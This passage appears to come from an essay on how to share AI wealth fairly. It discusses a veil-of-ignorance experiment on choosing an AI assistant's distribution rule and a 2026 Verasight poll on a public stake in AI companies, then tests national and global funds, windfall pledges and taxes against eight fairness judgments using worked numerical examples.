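Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for real rewards. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Some positions in the group had far more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who already had the most. Participants chose which rule the assistant would follow, some knowing their own position and others not.

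| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds of helping the worst off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral names for the two rules | No clear difference |

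Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of those who knew their position chose to help the worst off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates. The first study's estimate of 9.3 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2.7 to 37.6.

The researchers then gave people a new position and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, some people had chosen to help the worst off, had received that help, and then moved to a better position where they would lose it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching did switch, whether or not they had first chosen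 behind the veil. Asking people to choose again is a useful test of a considered judgment because it shows whether they keep a rule when it puts them at a disadvantage.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitudes to risk. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness because it sounded respectable, not because it had guided their choice.

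The fourth and fifth studies raise doubts about what people were judging. In the fourth, participants favoured the worst-off position although they knew the other players were programs, which have no use for a fair share. In the fifth, the researchers replaced descriptions such as "Collect as many trees as possible" with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the difference was no longer clear. With only 235 people, the fifth study was too small to show that the effect disappeared, but it suggests that the descriptions may have influenced the earlier results.

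Participants chose between only two options, so their support for the worst off is compatible with a floor, with priority or with the difference principle. Also, nobody in the group had earned or paid for the assistant's help. In an interview with Nautilus, *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the research a proof of concept with a fairly small number of online participants in the United Kingdom. They told PsyPost that they would like to see it repeated with other uses of AI and in other cultures.

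### Polls on AI wealth

In July 2026, news outlets reported that nearly seven in ten Americans wanted AI companies to hand over half their shares. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* (2026) presented this as a radical idea that had become a majority position. The number comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), in which the American polling firm Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June.

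Verasight told half the respondents that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" and asked, "Do you support or oppose this proposal?" The other half got the same question with Bernie Sanders named as the senator.

| | Senator not named | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
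| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Support was 69% when the question did not name Sanders and 64% when it did. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample, which means about 4 points for each half, so the 5-point difference could be chance. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the proposal when the senator was unnamed. Republican support was 48% when the question named Sanders. Without his name, 81% of people under 30 were in favour, compared with 62% of those aged 65 and over.

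A majority of Republicans supported this large transfer, but most of the support was mild, and the question didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer. People often chose that answer elsewhere in the survey when they could. About a third chose it when Verasight asked why AI companies propose regulations, and 56% chose it when asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge a model's safety. If a third of both supporters and opponents had chosen it on the stock question, support would have been 46% and opposition 21%. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by two to one, but would not have been a majority.

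The form of the question matters as well. Earlier in June, Verasight gave about a thousand adults a list of AI policies and asked them to tick every one they wanted. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that a tax on AI that would pay people a dividend came first, with 39.9%, and that only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. These results are compatible with the 69%, because many people will agree to a plan put to them that they would not ask for themselves.

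The question about shares also left out most of what makes the plan controversial. It did not mention that the companies would receive no payment, that investors might put less money into AI afterwards, or that many of the companies make no profit. When a reporter asked Sanders about the lack of profit, he answered, "We will see what happens," according to Fortune. The question did not mention people abroad either, since the fund would belong to "the American public".

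### From a poll answer to a considered judgment

Everyone in the Verasight poll lives in the country that would own the fund, so self-interest alone could have produced a majority. The poll does not show why people answered as they did. Some may think the public deserves a return on its writing and its taxes, while others may want the money or dislike the companies. In the same survey, 37% of respondents thought AI companies do more harm than good, and 27% thought the opposite.

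A considered judgment also needs adequate information, and it should not depend on irrelevant details such as a senator's name. A better survey could start by separating people's judgments of fairness from their predictions about what the fund would do. It could ask them to assume that the fund pays every American $200 a year and that AI companies invest 10% less, and then ask whether that is fair. Repeating the question with larger drops in investment would show how much investment each person is willing to give up for the fund.

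Self-interest is harder to remove, but researchers can reduce it. They could ask about the ten-person world without telling participants which of the ten they would be, or have participants divide real money between strangers, as Almås and colleagues did. They could also ask the same question in the United States and in countries without AI companies. If Americans preferred to divide the owner's 130 among the seven nationals and Kenyans among all ten, at least one group's answers would probably reflect where they live. An answer both groups gave would deserve more weight.

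The survey would also need to show people what their answers commit them to. Suppose a woman supports the fund because AI companies built their models from everyone's writing. The interviewer could point out that "everyone" includes writers in Nigeria and India, who would receive nothing. The woman might then want to extend the fund to them, or decide that she really supports it because Americans will lose their jobs. Either change would bring her closer to reflective equilibrium. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people spend several days hearing and debating evidence, could do this for many people at once. The organisers would need to invite someone who thinks the transfer violates the shareholders' property rights, and someone from a country that the fund leaves out.

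Asking the same people again months later, and after their circumstances change, would show whether their judgments last. The harvesting game tested this on a small scale by moving people to new positions. A worker who supports a national fund while her job is at risk might see it differently once she has a secure one.

More reflection may not bring people closer together. In a laboratory experiment described by UniDistance, a Swiss university, Michael Kurschilgen prompted some participants to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before they made choices about money. They then behaved less selfishly, but their judgments of fairness moved further apart because each person followed their own ideal more closely. Showing people what their peers had chosen did not reduce the division. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did reach agreement, but they had to negotiate it and had money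 to gain from it. An assembly on AI wealth might need a vote or a compromise even if all its members had thought carefully and set their own interests aside.

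## The main proposals put to the test

Anyone can run a rough version of the test without waiting for a citizens' assembly. It requires a list of judgments, some of which have stronger evidence behind them than others. In the table, "widely supported" means that experiments found broad agreement, "disputed" means that people disagree, and "untested" means that no study described so far has examined the question directly.

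| Short name | Judgment | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | Nobody should end up worse off than before AI through no fault of their own | Disputed |
| Minimum | Nobody should lack a decent minimum when supplying it costs little | Widely supported |
| Reward | Builders and investors may keep more than other people | Widely supported |
| Birthplace | Where people were born should not decide whether they get a share | Disputed |
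| Risk | People whom others endanger without consent should get something for it | Untested |
| Independence | Nobody should depend on the goodwill of a few | Untested |
| Property | Governments should not overturn lawful property lightly | Disputed |
| Total | Sharing should not shrink the total so far that the worst off lose | Untested |

The students who chose an income floor support Minimum, though they were choosing for their own group and not for foreigners. Reward fits the finding that people accept far more inequality from merit than from luck. The same research found people divided about luck itself, which is why No loss is disputed. A bookkeeper replaced by AI has had bad luck, and some people think that gives her no claim on anyone. Many feel that the lottery of birth is unfair, but fewer accept a duty to correct it. On Property, most Americans in one poll backed taking half of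 the AI companies' shares, but the question omitted the fact that the companies would get nothing in return. For Total, experiments have tested whether people mind losing part of the money, not whether they think it acceptable for the poorest to lose.

An untested judgment can still be a good one, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn defend a general version of Risk, which they call the "Risk Compensation Principle". It applies especially when nobody could pay the victims afterwards, for instance because the company was bankrupt. They also warn that charging innovators for the dangers they create, without crediting them for the benefits, could leave worse incentives than ignoring both.

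Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and philosophers disagree about whether a starting judgment deserves any presumption in its favour. A weak presumption seems reasonable for the two widely supported judgments. The other six should be kept only if they still seem right after comparison with cases.

### Six arrangements

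Under taxed cash payments, the government takes 25% of the owner's income and divides it among the seven nationals. The national fund owns half of the owner's extra 260 and pays the same seven people, and the global fund uses an identical stake to pay all ten. Under open global investment, the workers have bought 13% of the shares. For company pledges, ten equal companies have signed windfall clauses at the suggested rates, and the money goes to the poorest first. (This global fund is far more generous than the one the UN has proposed.)

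A decent minimum again costs 6. Each of the nine non-owners faces a 1% yearly chance of losing 200, so Risk requires paying each of them 2. A worker who lost 10 in wages needs 12 to satisfy both No loss and Risk, because the same payment cannot settle both claims.

| | No policy | Taxed cash payments | National fund | Open global investment | Company pledges | Global fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
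| Owner's income | 328 | 257.7 | 216.6 | 294 | 270 | 211 |
| Each worker's income | 10 | 21.7 | 28.6 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 23 |
| Income of each person abroad | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14.4 | 17 |
| No loss | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Minimum | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Reward | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Birthplace | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partly | Pass | Pass |
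| Risk | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Independence | Fail | Partly | Partly | Fail | Fail | Partly |
| Property | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Total | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Eleven of the failures occur because four of the arrangements leave the three people abroad with 4. Bringing all three up to the minimum would take only 6. Open investment partly satisfies Birthplace because no rule excludes foreigners, and a Brazilian with savings could buy shares. This would not satisfy Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who want people to receive a benefit and not just a chance they cannot afford. They call arrangements that ignore everyone's claim "presumptively unjust".

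The workers end up with less than their original 20 under open investment, company pledges or no policy at all. Cash payments restore their wages but leave 1.7 to compensate them for the risk, slightly less than the 2 they are due. These results also depend on the forecast. If taking half of the owner's gain halved the gain itself, each worker would have 19.3 under the national fund and 16.5 under the global fund, so both funds would fail No loss.

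Both funds fail Property because the government takes shares without paying for them. The cash payments pass because owners invest knowing that governments tax income, although a strict libertarian would say they fail too.

Cash payments and the national fund could also hurt the poorest. If investors built less, people abroad might wait longer for a new medicine, and neither arrangement would compensate them. The global fund could cause the same delay, but it pays each of them 13 a year, so they would lose overall only if the harm from the delay outweighed that payment.

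Independence is the hardest judgment to satisfy. With no policy, the owner no longer needs the workers and has little reason to listen to them. Open investment can leave founders with nearly all the votes, and people without shares have no say. A company can choose not to sign a pledge, and even a binding pledge could lapse. *The Windfall Clause* suggests that a contract might release a company once its taxes and donations together pass some limit. If so, a tax that pays only people in the company's own country could end the payments abroad. The cash payments and the two funds do better because the workers can vote for the government that pays them. But the owner can lobby that government, and the people abroad cannot vote for it.

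The global fund and company pledges each pass six of the eight tests, and the fund also partly satisfies Independence. A reader may still prefer the pledges if they care more about Property, which the fund fails, than about No loss and Independence, which the pledges fail. The tests also don't cover whether anyone would adopt a proposal. Even Sanders's national fund had no official cosponsors when he introduced it, according to Fortune.

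### Birthplace against the national fund

The Sanders bill pays only people in the United States, so a better forecast cannot remove this conflict. Sanders's own argument for the fund is broader. In a speech quoted by Thomson Reuters, he said that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that its wealth "must benefit humanity".

Suppose a defender of the fund believes that a nation may keep what its companies earn. If she sees nothing wrong with Norway spending its oil money on Norwegians, that example supports her view. She can test the principle by imagining that the owner lives in the poor country and everything else stays the same. A national fund there would divide the 130 equally among the owner and his three new compatriots, giving each of them 32.5. The six workers across the border would get nothing, even though AI had halved their wages.

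If she thinks those workers have a claim, it must be because AI cost them their wages, which has nothing to do with nationality. She could make similar arguments about danger and extreme poverty. So she revises her principle to say that people in any country can have claims based on lost wages, imposed risk and the need for a decent minimum, and that the nation may keep whatever remains.

Her critic starts from Birthplace and prefers to divide the 130 equally among all ten people. The workers are a problem for the critic too, because the owner gets the same 13 as a worker who lost 10. The critic can revise her view so that the fund settles particular claims first and divides only the rest equally.

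They now agree on 84 of the 130. Lost wages account for 60, risk for 18, and raising the people abroad to the minimum for 6. They still disagree about who should share the other 46.

| Arrangement | Owner | Each worker | Each person abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| National fund, original | 216.6 | 28.6 | 4 |
| National fund, revised | 204.6 | 28.6 | 8 |
| Global fund, revised | 202.6 | 26.6 | 12.6 |
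| Global fund, original | 211 | 23 | 17 |

The revised national fund doubles incomes abroad without taking anything from the workers. The money comes from the owner, whose payment from the fund falls from 18.6 to 6.6. The workers' incomes stay exactly the same only because of the numbers in this example, but any equal national payment gives some money to citizens who are already rich. Someone who wants to put compatriots first can therefore often help foreigners without hurting the compatriots she is worried about.

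A defender of the original fund could instead accept that the workers in the reversed case have no claim. Her view would then be consistent, and the test would give her no further reason to change it.

### Property against a compulsory stake

Part of this dispute is about size. Euronews (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he supported the general idea of a public stake, but not one of 50%. A stake of any size is compatible with Property if the shareholders agree to it, but taking shares from people who object conflicts with Property.

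Suppose two shareholders each own a tenth of a company like the one in the earlier example of buying early. One paid 26 when the company had a 10% chance of success. The other, a pension fund, paid 260 after the company had succeeded. If the government takes half of each holding, the early investor still has shares worth 130, five times what she paid. The pension fund, which never had a windfall, loses 130.

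Someone who supports the stake because the public should share in a windfall has a reason to treat these two differently. She could revise the proposal so that the government takes shares worth half of what each shareholder has gained since buying. The early investor would then hand over shares worth 117, and the pension fund none.

The defender of Property has to revise something too. If she objects to every law that makes shares less valuable, she must also object to ordinary taxes, since a permanent 50% tax on profits would reduce the share price about as much as the stake would. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the deeper objection that ownership puts duties on everyone else, and that the fact that one person built something does not explain why others must respect an exclusive claim to it. This argument is weaker against the pension fund, which invented nothing and relied on the law when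 it bought its shares. She can keep most of her judgment by protecting what people paid for their property, but not every later rise in its price.

This compromise raises less money. If early investors held half of the company and late buyers the other half, the public would get 22.5% of the shares and 58.5 a year instead of 130. That is 25.5 less than the 84 needed for lost wages, risk and the minimum. An ordinary tax of about 13% on the remaining 201.5 would make up the difference.

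A follower of Nozick would reject the compromise, because he thinks the early investor is entitled to her whole gain if she bought the shares fairly. To reach equilibrium, he would have to give up No loss and treat Minimum as a reason for charity that nobody may enforce.

### If automation is partial or the gains are very large

Suppose AI adds only 40 to the world's income, because it can do some jobs but not others. Three workers' incomes fall from 20 to 10, while those of the other three, whose jobs still need a person, rise to 30. The owner's income rises from 68 to 108. At the other extreme, suppose the owner's income is 20,000 and everyone else's is the same as in the main example. The table applies the six arrangements to both worlds.

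| Arrangement | Partial automation: each displaced worker | Partial automation: each person abroad | Very large gains: each worker | Very large gains: each person abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Taxed cash payments | 13.9 | 4 | 724 | 4 |
| National fund | 12.9 | 4 | 1,434 | 4 |
| Open global investment | 10.9 | 4 | 442 | 4 |
| Company pledges | 10 | 9.7 | 410 | 410 |
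| Global fund | 12 | 6 | 1,007 | 1,001 |

Under partial automation, cash payments and both funds now fail No loss, because they spread a small gain over everybody when only three people have lost wages. Paying 10 to each of the seven nationals would cost 70, more than the owner's gain, while paying 10 to each displaced worker would cost 30. A 43% tax on everyone's gains would raise that 30, with each of the three lucky workers paying 4.3. The global fund also fails Risk, because its payment of 2 only brings the people abroad up to the minimum and leaves nothing to cover the danger they face.

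Growiec and colleagues rank policies in much the same order under partial and full automation. But they measure inequality across a whole population, so a policy can do well by their measure and still leave three particular people much poorer than before.

When the gains are very large, open investment and company pledges go from failing No loss to passing it. Failing Minimum also becomes much harder to excuse. For example, the national fund pays each worker more than seventy times her old income but leaves the people abroad with 4, although bringing them up to the minimum would cost only 0.03% of the owner's income.

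The conflict over Property nearly disappears if we consider only income. A 1% tax on the owner would give each of the other nine people 22, enough to satisfy No loss, Minimum and Risk, so it would be hard to justify taking half of his shares for the money alone.

The case for a large public stake then rests mainly on Independence. Bostrom imagines a future so rich that one person owns 1,000 galaxies. If that person were slightly generous and gave away 0.1%, everybody alive could have ten solar systems. This would satisfy Minimum beyond anything people now hope for but fail Independence, because everyone would depend on one person's generosity. Bostrom doubts that states, charities and philanthropists would necessarily behave the same way after such a transformation.

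### A floor, a stake and a return for builders

A combination might pass where each arrangement fails alone. The philosopher John Broome, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, held that stronger claims call for more satisfaction than weaker ones, but that weaker claims still "require some satisfaction". A scheme along these lines could have three parts:

- The owner keeps the first 60 of his extra 260, which was enough to make him build the AI, and 40% of the other 200.
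- Everyone in the world holds an equal stake in the remaining 120. Nobody can sell their stake, and it pays each person 12.
- Ordinary taxes guarantee everyone a floor of 6, even in years when the stake pays nothing.

The owner ends up with 220, each worker with 22 and each person abroad with 16. Each worker gets her old wages back, plus 2 for the risk. If the AI income disappeared and the owner fell back to 68, lifting the people abroad to the floor would cost him 6, or about 9% of his income. The scheme passes Total because he still has a good reason to build. It also passes Property if the government announces the rules before he invests, though not for readers who reject any tax of this kind. For companies that already exist, a government could combine the revised stake with an ordinary tax.

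It fails Independence. The company, the courts and the police are all in the owner's country. If that country stopped paying the three people abroad, it would save 36 a year, or about 5 for each of its seven citizens. All seven would have a reason to vote for the cut, while the people abroad would have no vote and nobody would need their labour.

Bostrom's technical lock, which would let a large enough group of countries shut down the data centres, could give the people abroad some leverage. But poor countries would need enough of the keys to influence the decision, and the country with the AI companies would have to accept that others could shut the data centres down. Growiec and colleagues mention another proposal, from Garman (2025), that would base each company's contributions to a fund on its sales in each country. Every country could then collect for itself, but countries whose people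 can afford very little AI would collect very little.

The scheme also fails under partial automation. The owner gains 40, less than the 60 the scheme reserves for him, so the stake pays nothing and the displaced workers remain at 10. Insurance for lost wages would fix this, but the money would have to come from a return that is already smaller than the builder hoped for. The scheme's designer would have to decide whether No loss matters more than keeping the promise to investors.

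### Readers who start from other judgments

The owner could satisfy the two widely supported judgments by giving 2 to each person abroad and keeping everything else. The case for sharing more than 6 of the extra 260 therefore depends on judgments that are disputed or untested.

A libertarian who rejects No loss and Birthplace may still accept Risk, because endangering people without their consent can violate their rights. The owner would then owe 2 to each of the other nine people, which would leave him with 310, the workers with 12, and the people abroad with 6. The narrowest duty to help would also leave the people abroad with 6, but the libertarian would see the payment as compensation for danger.

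An egalitarian who rejects Reward would see no reason to let the owner keep more than anyone else. If the total stayed at 400, she would give everybody 40. If high taxes reduced the total, she would have to choose between equality and higher incomes for the poor. If she accepted Total, she would stop raising taxes before the worst off began to lose income.

Someone who puts Independence first would reject all six arrangements and probably the combination too. She might prefer a small payment that nobody could stop over a large one that depended on another country's parliament. She might also want governments to hold back the technology until they found a way to spread control over it.
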